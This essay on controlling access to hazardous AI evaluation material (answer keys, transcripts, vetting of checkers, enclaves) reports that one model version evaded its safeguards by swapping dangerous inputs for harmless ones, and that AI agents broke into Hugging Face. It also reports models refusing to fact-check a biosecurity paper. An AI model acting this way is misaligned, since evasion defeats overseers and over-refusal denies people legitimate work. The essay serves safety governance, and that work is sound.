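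This timetable suits an AI evaluation rather well. An evaluator could complete Part I while writing the items and Part II after some trial runs. The final repeat would cover the transcripts, which do not exist until the model has taken the test.

For the scoring, the leader answers four questions about likelihood and four about consequences on scales from 1 to 5. The averages, after an adjustment, give a position on a five-by-five matrix, which leads to one of four outcomes:

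- Low risk: no restriction.
- Intermediate risk: publish the results without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive datasets.
- High risk: share the results only with selected people who need to know them.
- Critical risk: do not do the research.

A likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, for example, means intermediate risk.

The matrix is least reliable for very unlikely and very severe events, which account for most of the worry about these tests. Atanda and colleagues point out that it can put probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same band. Misuse that would kill 100,000 people would then get the same score whether the expected number of deaths was 10 or 1,000. They recommend calculating expected harm directly for such events, which is sensible but requires a probability that nobody can estimate well, since there is no track record of people misusing answer keys. The matrix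 is probably more useful for ranking the items within one test than for deciding whether any of them is safe.

### What developers can still publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard with 28 criteria for what an AI company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can judge the results. It is not meant to force companies to reveal anything dangerous, and it gives three examples of what they should withhold: detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on carrying out critical parts of an attack, and on specific pathogens where the details are not widely known.

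The company should still publish information that would not help anyone in a laboratory. This includes the number of items, the format of the answers, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how often the graders agreed. The company should also name the model version and the safeguards that were active, and report average or best scores with their uncertainty, along with human scores for comparison or a reason for having none.

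The standard also calls for at least one sample item with an answer, though the company may redact major parts of it. McCaslin and colleagues' invented sample leaves out the pathogen and all the laboratory steps, but the reader can still see that the missing protocol is about 600 words long and that the question is of roughly average difficulty for the test.

They handle elicitation similarly. Their model text reports that testers spent 240 person-hours developing 89 techniques for getting past safeguards, but it doesn't explain any of the techniques. Outsiders can judge from this how hard the testers tried, and attackers learn almost nothing.

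Under STREAM, a company that omits a hazardous detail loses no marks if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that body. This keeps the number of readers small, but everyone else has to trust those readers. STREAM grades the reporting rather than the test, so a badly flawed test can earn full marks as long as readers can see the flaws. If the flaw is in a withheld answer key, only the independent body can notice it.

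### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety in 2025, shows why one test may need several kinds of treatment. Its 322 questions are about failed experiments, and many include images. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop the multiple-choice questions. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style tests of facts miss troubleshooting, a major part of laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that the questions were meant to be impossible to find on the internet, and that many explicitly rely on tacit knowledge.

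This design makes the test more informative and more hazardous. A question that anyone can answer with a web search measures little of a model's ability and teaches a reader little. The VCT deliberately avoids such questions, so an evaluator can't easily argue that its answers are harmless because they are already public.

The questions show a reader which problems come up in practice and offer a short list of possible explanations. Most of the questions are probably mundane, because troubleshooting a vaccine project has a lot in common with troubleshooting something sinister. Publishing a few samples would do little harm. The full set is more sensitive because it lists the practical problems that dozens of specialists thought worth testing.

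A multiple-choice answer key is useless without the questions, but a reader who has both can learn which advice to follow. The questions and key together need the strictest treatment, although someone who only wants to check whether the questions are clear doesn't need the key.

AI models can answer many of the questions, so guarding the key might seem pointless. eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in spring 2025, about twice the experts' average. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) gives a score of about 61% for an early version of OpenAI's newest flagship with its biological filters switched off. That is about three percentage points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

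A novice would still learn something from the key. These scores leave out questions that a model refused to answer, so they overstate how much it would help an ordinary user, whose version has its safeguards on. Even a model that answered all 322 questions with 61% accuracy would get about 126 wrong, and a novice could not tell which ones without the key. As scores approach 100%, this argument will weaken, and the value of restricting the key will depend mostly on whether models' safeguards hold.

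The scores themselves can be public, and SecureBio displays them on an online dashboard. Someone with bad intentions could use it to pick the best model, but the leading models score so similarly that this would help them little. The public benefit is larger. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that speakers at a US congressional hearing on AI and biology referred to the VCT throughout. They also concede that nobody yet knows how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk, which is another reason to let people debate the scores publicly.

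### What SecureBio shares

SecureBio licenses evaluations to several leading AI companies, so the companies being tested are among its customers. When it runs private tests for them, it withholds the solutions and scoring information and reports only overall statistics. It also keeps a holdout set, a separate group of tasks that no outside organisation sees. If a model does much better on the other tasks than on the holdout set, some of the other tasks have probably leaked.

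Mueller and Donoughe describe three of the organisation's newer biology benchmarks as non-public. SecureBio's principles do not explicitly state which of these rules apply to the VCT. An undated SecureBio document about a test of practical laboratory questions says the test will not be open access, but people may get conditional access on request.

SecureBio lists its rules on solutions, summary scores and holdout sets as ways of protecting the integrity of its tests. Summary scores, for instance, stop a developer from training towards particular tasks. Under a separate rule about public danger, SecureBio withholds material if consultation with academics, civil society or governments suggests it is hazardous, or if it belongs to the refusal set of BioTIER, SecureBio's benchmark of biology requests that models should or should not refuse. Checking against an existing list is quick and fairly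 consistent, but the list can contain only what its writers thought of.

### Transcripts nobody has reviewed

A team can sort 322 questions once and keep the result, but it has to sort new transcripts after every run because each run can produce something nobody has seen before.

The amount of material is a problem in itself. SecureBio bases each VCT score in its December report on at least 10 runs, which produce at least 3,220 replies for each version of the model, or 12,880 for the four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra in its chart. At five minutes each, they would take one person more than 1,000 hours to read. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access to the model on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November. Replies to multiple-choice questions may take less than five minutes to read, but the record of an AI agent working through a long task could take hours.

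Reading a sample does not solve this. If one reply in 1,000 were hazardous, the 12,880 replies would contain about 13 hazardous ones, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. McCaslin and colleagues similarly argue that a model's best score may matter more than its average, because a single dangerous answer can be enough. It is therefore safer to restrict each transcript until someone has read it and to release transcripts individually.

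Evaluators also have good reason to produce the most hazardous transcripts on purpose. A refusal does not show whether a model could have answered, so OpenAI gave SecureBio an unreleased "railfree" version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent can get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The railfree version refused none of the test's requests and scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra.

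SecureBio published these scores, along with an embarrassing finding about safeguards. An early version with its outer filters off refused only 2.1% of the requests in the same test, although comparable earlier models had refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had also refused every request. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. This fixed the weakness before SecureBio published on 2 December, which removed most of the danger in describing it. SecureBio's account reports how often the model helped, but it includes no test questions, answers or transcripts that would show readers how it helped.

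SecureBio also noticed that the early version sometimes swapped the dangerous input for a harmless one and then kept helping. Someone could still apply that help to a harmful input. A reviewer who searched the transcripts for the names of dangerous pathogens might mark these transcripts as safe.

OpenAI was more secretive about an exercise of its own, which *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length. Two leading experts in pandemic science tested whether a few open-ended prompts could draw dangerous ideas out of the railfree model. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI published only their overall verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats.

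This is a reasonable way to treat transcripts that might contain a new idea hazard, but the verdict is hard to weigh. The quoted passage omits how long the experts spent, which would have been safe to disclose. A reassuring verdict is also easier to publish than an alarming one, from which attackers would learn that the model was worth asking. If companies publish only the reassuring verdicts, readers will eventually learn to treat a missing verdict as a sign of an alarming one.

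### How sorting fails

Evaluators who are unsure will tend to restrict too much, since withholding harmless material rarely gets anyone into trouble. Clear guidance on which biological data pose meaningful risks would help, but a specialist quoted in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says there is none. Some developers therefore guess, and leave viral data out of their models' training altogether.

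Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, describes a related problem in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). He asked a group of AI agents to check the facts in his review of biosecurity tests, which he was about to publish openly. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point, apparently because of the subject. He reread the paper himself instead, and he warns that he may have missed mistakes. An evaluator who hopes to have AI models sort 12,880 transcripts should expect similar refusals. Errors are also more likely to survive in an over-restricted answer key, because fewer people can look for them.

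Sorting items one at a time can also miss a danger that arises only when a reader combines them. The VCT's 322 questions form 51,681 pairs and about 5.5 million groups of three, which is too many to check. A more practical method is for the evaluator to label each item with the stage of laboratory work it concerns, then limit how many items from connected stages it publishes. The labelled list would itself roughly outline a dangerous project, so it should be kept with the answer key.

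Finally, someone has to read the material to classify it. If two reviewers each read all 322 questions and their answers, that could add up to 644 exposures before any outside checker sees the material. The people who wrote the questions already know the answers, so it makes sense for them to do the first sort, much as RAND's process starts with the project's own team. A second reviewer could then read only the items the writers found doubtful and a random sample of those they called harmless.

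Suppose the writers mark 50 of the 322 items as doubtful, and the reviewer reads those plus 30 of the other 272, for a total of 80. If the writers wrongly called a tenth of the 272 harmless, her sample would include at least one of those mistakes about 96% of the time. If they made only one mistake, she would have an 11% chance of finding it. The sample is a good check on careless labelling, but it would probably miss a single hazardous item, which may be all a reader needs.

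## Deciding who may read it and for what purpose

Part of a test stays restricted after sorting, and outside checkers will ask to read it. Readers keep what they learn, so choosing which projects and people to approve matters far more than in an ordinary enclave.

### What a checker needs to read

SecureLab's project control requires research to serve the public good. Almost any check of a weapons-related test would meet that requirement, since the public benefits from knowing whether the results are right. A more useful criterion is whether the checker needs to read hazardous material to do the proposed work. Governments call this rule "need to know", and it lets a person see restricted information only if a specific duty requires it. American advisers wanted to apply it to the disputed bird flu papers.

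"Checking an evaluation" covers several jobs. OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and direct questioning of the model by specialists. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outsiders who apply their own methods and others who add to a developer's capacity. Someone who brings her own test doesn't need the developer's test items. A specialist who questions the model may not need them either, although she will see the model's answers, as Relman did.

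| What the checker wants to do | Does a person have to read hazardous material? | What can replace some or all of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a score | No | A program that processes the files and returns the score |
| Check multiple-choice grading | No | A program that compares letters |
| Check the grading of open answers | Yes, a sample | Figures on how often graders agreed, to choose the sample |
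| Judge whether items are valid | Yes | Very little |
| Repeat the elicitation | The methods, yes; the replies, often not | Harmless tasks of similar difficulty |
| Look for cheating by the model | Sometimes | Transcripts without the technical passages |

How many open answers a checker must read depends on the claim she is checking. If she reads 60 randomly chosen replies and finds no grading errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the grades are wrong. For ten runs of an open-answer test as long as the Virology Capabilities Test, she would be exposed to 60 replies instead of 3,220. This sample would not show that there are no errors at all.

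A checker could repeat the testers' elicitation methods on harmless tasks and see whether the model's performance improves. This would not show whether the methods overcame the model's refusals on dangerous subjects, but a program could count those refusals without displaying any replies.

Validity is the hardest thing to check without reading the questions, because the checker has to decide whether each question measures something that matters and whether its official answer is correct. Rerunning the scoring would not reveal a wrong answer key, because the key would produce the same wrong score every time.

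An application should name the claim the checker doubts, the material she wants to read and the finding that would change her mind. It should also explain why less access would not be enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received non-public evidence for its pilot review of an Anthropic risk report as existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A written answer could often replace a hazardous document, for instance when the question is how many specialists approved the answer key. The checker then has to trust whoever wrote the answer, so she should be able to ask for a few of the underlying records.

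### Competence and trustworthiness

SecureLab's accreditation is a sensible defence against honest mistakes and cut corners. *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis*, which proposes seven levels of access for data archives, describes misconduct similarly. Its examples are trying to find a specific person or household, and breaking disclosure rules in papers and presentations. Someone could do neither and still use an answer key to help make a weapon.

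Requiring readers of hazardous material to be competent works against safety, because it selects people who could use what they read. An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving each item to a specialist in exactly that subject, who probably has little to learn from it.

Vetting assesses what a person might do with the knowledge, including her intentions, her reliability and the pressure others could put on her through debts, threats or family ties. Investigators for American security clearances consider all of these, and check finances, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal records. The United States also requires an FBI check before anyone works with certain dangerous pathogens. That check is mostly for listed disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction, so it reveals little about the intentions of a scientist with a clean record. For the most dangerous of these pathogens,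 laboratories must also assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterwards.

The conditions that AI companies publish for outside evaluators focus on what evaluators need to be good critics. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four that Anthropic considers necessary: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These do not address whether one of the evaluator's employees could misuse a dangerous answer, although Anthropic may check that separately.

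### More readers, more risk

Suppose each reader has a probability q of leaking something dangerous, deliberately or through carelessness. The probability that one reader does not leak is 1 − q, and the probability that none of n readers leaks is (1 − q)^n. The probability that at least one of them leaks is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.001, or one in a thousand, the result is 1.0% for 10 readers, 9.5% for 100 and 63.2% for 1,000.

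Nobody has measured q, the risk per reader, for people who read hazardous test items, and the value 0.001 was chosen only for convenience. If q were 0.01, ten readers would carry a total risk of 9.6%, about the same as a thousand readers with q at 0.0001. An evaluator can count readers but can only guess at q, so there is good reason to start by limiting the number of readers.

The formula assumes that every reader has the same q. Suppose 99 of 100 readers would never leak and one has a 10% chance of doing so. The average probability is still 0.001, and the total risk is 10%, close to the formula's 9.5%. Excluding that one reader would eliminate the risk, while excluding anyone else would not reduce it. Vetting can therefore help, provided it can identify that reader.

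The formula also assumes that readers act independently. Colleagues with a shared grievance might leak together, which would make it less likely that any leak occurs but worse when one does. The formula doesn't account for whether a leak reaches anyone who could use it.

The length of time over which a reader could leak an answer matters most. If each reader has a 0.1% risk of leaking it per year, ten readers who remember it for 30 years have about a 26% chance of at least one leak. An enclave that replaces its ten users every year still has ten users at any time, but an evaluator who did the same for a decade would have 100 people who remembered some of the material, most of them no longer under anyone's supervision.

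### How well vetting works

Nobody can test vetting by giving dangerous knowledge to people who failed it and counting how many misused it. If someone passes on what they remember reading, the leak may also never be discovered. The available evidence is therefore mostly calculations and case histories.

In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council calculated how polygraph tests, which some agencies use in vetting, would perform on 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. With a more lenient threshold, only 39 loyal employees would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. Any screening for a very rare trait has this difficulty. At the strict setting, a group of 100 virologists would lose about 16 people, probably none of them would-be attackers, and there may be few others who can do the work.

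The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Bruce Ivins is a closer case because he was a scientist with legitimate access to the anthrax he studied at a US Army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax in the letters came from. A panel of behavioural experts studied his records and judged that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the officials responsible for clearances had known about it.

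If the FBI and the panel were right, better vetting could have stopped him, because the warning signs were already on record. Ames's case is harder to explain that way. Both cases are also a biased sample, because someone who would have done harm but was kept out by vetting never becomes a famous failure. Vetting probably lowers q, but an access plan should not depend on a particular estimate of how much.

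Vetting for hostile intent can also miss a reader who leaks out of conscience. She might decide that a company is hiding a danger and that the public has to see the evidence. The evaluator can make such a leak less likely by naming someone outside the company with whom she is allowed to share the full material.

### What a contract can do about memory

A reader's promise not to disclose what she learned can outlast her access. Americans who receive classified information sign an agreement that binds them for life, even after they leave government, unless they are released from it. A similar duty for test items could end when a reviewer decides that an item is no longer dangerous.

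Some officials also have to submit their writing for approval, a system called prepublication review. The former CIA officer Frank Snepp published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that he had broken his agreement and had to give up his profits, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. Prepublication review does not work well once a text is in circulation. In 2020 a judge declined to block a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, because copies had already gone out across the country.

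Prepublication review resembles an enclave's output checking, except that it applies to the person instead of the project. It should work well with an honest virologist who isn't sure whether a paragraph in her next paper reveals too much. But it would not cover a conversation at a conference, or someone who intended to use an answer herself without publishing anything. It could also suppress criticism if the developer did the reviewing. The agreement should limit reviewers to removing hazardous technical detail and give them a deadline.

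Some commercial confidentiality agreements contain a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient use information that its staff retain in unaided memory, the opposite of what an evaluator needs. These clauses usually exclude anything memorised on purpose. They are common in the software industry, where a large company that looks at a start-up's plans wants to avoid being sued if one of its engineers has a similar idea.

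A residuals clause would let someone who has read an answer key use whatever she remembers of it, and an enclave cannot stop her from remembering. An evaluator who adapts an ordinary commercial agreement should check for such a clause and remove it. Banning the use of anything remembered would be too strict, because a virologist who learned a better way to keep cells healthy would then risk a breach every time she went to work. The agreement could instead forbid readers to disclose the items or use them for harm, and name someone to ask about doubtful cases. Neither rule would stop a person who was willing to break the law, but careful readers could follow the second.

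### Dividing the material

An evaluator can also divide a test among readers so that no one sees all of it. Suppose a test has 300 items, each reader has a probability q of 0.001 of leaking, and anyone who leaks gives away every item she has read. If one person reads the whole test, there is a 0.1% chance that all 300 items leak. If ten people read 30 items each, the chance of at least one leak rises to 1.0%, but each leak contains only 30 items. The expected number of leaked items is 0.3 in both cases.

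Splitting items among several readers helps when the items are more dangerous together than apart, as when they cover consecutive stages of a project, but it can do harm when a single item is dangerous by itself. If any one of three items would be enough to cause harm, giving them to three readers instead of one makes it about three times as likely that at least one item leaks, so it would be better for one well-vetted person to read all three.

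Random division does not separate connected items very well. With ten groups of 30, any given pair has a 9.7% chance of landing in the same group. The evaluator can instead use the stage labels from the sorting and assign each reader one stage, which also makes it easier to match items with specialists. Readers assigned to different stages should preferably work in different departments.

If each reader sees only some of the questions, nobody can judge the test as a whole. Ten readers may each find their own 30 questions sensible without noticing that half the test concerns the same minor skill. One additional reader could study the list of topics and the number of questions on each, without seeing the answers. That list is sensitive too, but she would learn much less from it than from the full test.

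### What "employee-like access" includes

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed in September that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic, which he runs, committed to this at once. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would see what the company's own risk-assessment teams see and would publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would also adopt the idea, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

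Giving an outsider an ordinary employee's access is a vague standard because employees don't all see the same things. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing one of its models, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Companies have published little about which employees may read hazardous test material. The two pandemic experts who probed GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI shared no details outside the testing group, which suggests that most employees could not read the transcripts of those tests, and an outsider with the same access might not see any either.

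Under an arrangement that began in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its risk-assessment teams, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. These exclusions protect customers, legal advice and trade secrets, but hazardous knowledge is not listed among them. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

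Anthropic gives METR the highest of three levels of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* places SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so the evaluator with the least freedom to publish probably has the most hazardous subject. There is a good argument for SecureBio's narrow access but a weaker one for the approval requirement, because Anthropic could add hazardous technical detail to the redaction categories and let SecureBio publish the rest freely. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

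In November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first group of assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's rule that assessors receive resources "based on what each evaluation needs". These can include source code, training and evaluation data, and unreleased model versions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for a secure workplace on its premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

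This is close to a need-to-know rule, and the pilots differ accordingly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Both pilots concern how models behave, and neither sets out to check a test of weapons knowledge, so they may show how companies handle confidential material but not much about how companies would handle a dangerous answer key.

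Critics think OpenAI has applied its rule too strictly. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal chat. She values interviews because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on its approved list.

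Von Arx's complaint also applies to the necessity test proposed here, because a checker cannot explain why she needs to read something she doesn't know exists. The best answer is to apply the test only to technical content that could help someone cause harm. Conversations about missed deadlines, disputed results or doubts among the staff rarely contain such content, so a checker should not have to justify reading each one in advance.

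### Small circles and independent criticism

Limiting the number of readers may keep knowledge from spreading, but it also leaves fewer people to notice mistakes, and the developer may choose who those people are. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team and decides which employees the team may speak to. An assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften her criticism, even if nobody asks her to.

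A small team may also have too little time. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

A company's own checks may not make up for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies and gave seven of them zero on the criterion of involving internal auditors. The scores are based on the written policies, so actual practice may be better.

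The depth of a review can matter more than the number of reviewers. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A hundred outsiders reading a published summary would probably not have found them. Most of a weapons-related test can also remain open to public criticism if the evaluator publishes the test's design, the scores and the number of people who checked the answer key. The small group with access then has to answer only the questions that require reading hazardous material.

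The choice of readers is harder to defend, and the law may not settle it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, but the developers will commission the audits themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could give a government some say in who the evaluators are. A public body could keep a list of vetted specialists, assign them to tests, and let the developer object to a specialist only for stated reasons.

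Whoever runs the list should be careful with decisions by consensus. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes a workshop at which James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience recalled a review of a paper on weaknesses in DNA screening. The reviewers' opinions varied widely, and the most cautious had outsized influence because the process removed information until everyone was satisfied. A panel that admitted only readers acceptable to every member would probably also give its most cautious members outsized influence, and it could easily reject a known critic.

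The people given access should also judge whether the developer has withheld too much. Reviewers don't always do this. In its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence but did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms from Apollo that are more useful to the public. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can assess.

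Admitting a few independent critics would add little to the risk of a leak. With q at 0.001, going from 10 readers to 12 raises the chance of a leak from 1.0% to 1.2%. That is probably worth the added risk if the two new readers have no financial tie to the developer and may publish a dissent. The formula would become a strong argument against admitting critics only if the number of readers grew into the hundreds.

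## Controls on the workplace, the data and the results

After approving a reader, the evaluator still has to decide where she reads, which version of the material she sees and what she may publish afterwards. Data enclaves have long-established controls for all three, most of them meant to keep files inside the enclave.

Most enclaves also assume a fairly mild threat from their own users. In the enclave design by Arenas and colleagues, the controls get stricter over five tiers, from 0 to 4. At Tier 3 they expect attacks from outside, for example by activists or ordinary criminals. They consider hostile people joining the project team a significant risk only at Tier 4, and they advise anyone who suspects that a project's data belong in that tier to reconsider the whole project. A dangerous answer key would plausibly belong in Tier 4, because hostile states might want it. An evaluator therefore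 can't assume that the usual controls are strict enough.

### Copying, phones and notes

An enclave prevents downloads by keeping the files on its own computers and sending users only a picture of the desktop. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also blocks the clipboard in its enclave, so users cannot paste text from it into documents on their own machines. A ban on printing prevents users from making paper copies.

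In a privacy enclave, these bans stop someone from taking the records of thousands of people at once. They are just as useful for a test of hazardous knowledge, because anyone with a complete copy of 300 items would have everything in them and could pass it on without losing any detail.

No software can stop a reader at home from photographing her own screen. At five seconds a page, she could photograph 300 one-page items in 25 minutes. If each item and its answer came to 150 words, copying all 45,000 words by hand at 20 words a minute would take about 37 hours, but copying one item and its answer would take less than eight minutes. A ban on phones therefore protects the whole test. A ban on handwritten notes mainly protects single answers, and a reader could still get around it by memorising 150 words.

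A checker who can't take notes will also do worse work, because she has to compare answers, keep track of her doubts and quote evidence for her conclusions. The evaluator can let her write as much as she likes, provided the notes stay in the enclave and she drafts her report there.

If these bans fail, a copy may turn up outside the enclave, or an AI model may reproduce the items word for word. Either sign could take years to appear, and a thief who kept the copy to herself would leave no sign. The evaluator should therefore test the bans directly, for instance by asking a colleague to try to smuggle out a harmless dummy file.

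### Cutting off the internet

The Turing Institute blocks outgoing connections from its enclave unless a function such as system updates requires them. In a privacy enclave, this stops users from uploading records and makes it harder for malicious software inside to steal data.

The same block is valuable for test items, partly because a checker who was unsure about an answer might otherwise paste the item into a commercial chatbot and ask for an explanation. She would mean no harm, but the item would be on a company's servers, and the company might train a model on it. Even a web search could reveal what the test is about.

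A checker without internet access cannot look up the scientific papers she needs to judge an answer. For its most sensitive projects, the Turing Institute keeps a local copy of the software packages that users would normally download. An evaluator could keep a library of papers inside the enclave in the same way. The library should be broad, because a narrow selection would hint at the answers.

A leak through the network should appear as unexpected traffic in the firewall's logs, but someone has to check them to notice it. In its self-assessment, the Turing Institute gave itself zero for monitoring its enclave for configuration mistakes. It noted that the logs would show unexpected connections, which would help an investigator after a leak but would not necessarily prevent one.

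### Supervised rooms and session logs

In a supervised room, the reader uses the evaluator's computer, leaves her phone outside and works in sight of an attendant. The attendant can stop her from taking photographs and check that she is the approved person. That check would prevent the kind of borrowed login behind one of the UK Biobank listings. The reader has to travel and set aside time, so some of the few suitable specialists may decline.

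The supervisor of a privacy enclave can safely glance at a user's screen. A supervisor who glanced at hazardous items would become another reader of them, so she should sit where she can see the user but not the text.

A session recording of someone reading an answer key is another copy of the key, and anyone who reviews the recording is exposed to it. It is safer to log the item number, who read the item, and when they opened and closed it. If the evaluator also wants video, it should stay sealed until there is a specific reason to watch it.

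Such a log would have to be more detailed than the logs some enclaves keep. The Turing Institute gives everyone on a project access to that project's datasets and does not track which users open which datasets. This is reasonable when the whole team has permission to see everything, but an evaluator who wants to count exposures needs a record for each item.

A log can show that a reader had an answer open for 40 minutes, but not whether she memorised it, misunderstood it or spent the time on another task. Logs can still help detect when someone opens items outside her assignment, and they can narrow an investigation. If an item leaks and only 4 of 12 readers opened it, the other 8 are unlikely to be the source. The log cannot rule out that the item's author leaked it or that a stranger worked out the answer independently.

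A faulty log may look normal, so the evaluator can check it by opening items from a prearranged list in order and comparing the log with the list.

### The federal reading rooms

American law has a precedent for letting people read dangerous information without letting them take copies. Industrial sites that hold large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a plan for managing accident risks. Part of the plan describes hypothetical releases, including the worst case, and estimates how far the chemical would travel and how many people live within that distance.

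The EPA had designed the plans for publication on the internet. The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search the scenarios anonymously for a target. But people who live near a chemical plant have a good reason to know what might happen to them, and publicity can push companies to make their plants safer.

As a compromise, U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) required the government to give any member of the public access to paper copies of the scenarios for "a limited number" of sites, and let the government choose the number. The resulting rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), sets the limit at 10 sites per person per calendar month. It requires at least 50 reading rooms, where people can read the scenarios but may not remove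 or mechanically reproduce them. Visitors can also see the scenarios for every site that could affect the area where they live or work, and these sites don't count toward the 10.

The arrangement is still in force. The visitor instructions in EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, updated in November 2025, give the same limit, ban photocopying and explicitly allow notes.

The EPA and the Justice Department explained their choices in the Federal Register's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000). They wanted to make it hard for anyone to collect enough scenarios to build an online database. They also wanted most people to be able to read about all the sites in their county, and 82% of the counties with such sites had 10 or fewer.

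The limit works well against one person who wants to read about many sites. The programme covered over 15,000 sites, so reading about all of them at 10 a month would take at least 125 years. A group of about 1,500 people could do it in a month. One commenter wanted the limit to apply to organisations for this reason, but the agencies replied that the statute gave access to every individual.

Other commenters complained that visitors could copy the scenarios by hand and post them online. The agencies answered that Congress had banned mechanical and electronic copying elsewhere in the statute without mentioning handwriting. They added that access would be much less useful if people had to rely on memory. They also considered handwritten notes less dangerous than official documents, because strangers would have less reason to trust them and turning them into a database would take a lot of work.

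Those arguments are good for chemical sites, where the main worry was a searchable collection, but much weaker for an answer key. A note that identifies the one approach that works may be a single line long, and its writer can use it herself without having to persuade anyone that it is accurate.

Enforcement in the reading rooms is light. To read about the 10 sites, a visitor shows photo identification, signs a sheet and certifies that she has not exceeded the limit. Staff check the month's sheets for her name. The agencies decided against a national database, so to stop someone from exceeding the limit by using several rooms, they rely largely on the certificate, which carries criminal penalties for lying. They expected the identity check to discourage criminals, who prefer to hide what they are doing.

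The law also does little to restrict what ordinary visitors do with their notes. The disclosure ban enacted by the U.S. Congress applies to officials and approved researchers. Even officials may describe the contents to the public, as long as they do not reproduce the relevant sections of the plan or the EPA's database. The law mostly limits copying and easy searching of the official documents, and individual facts can still circulate. Hazardous test material needs protection for the facts themselves.

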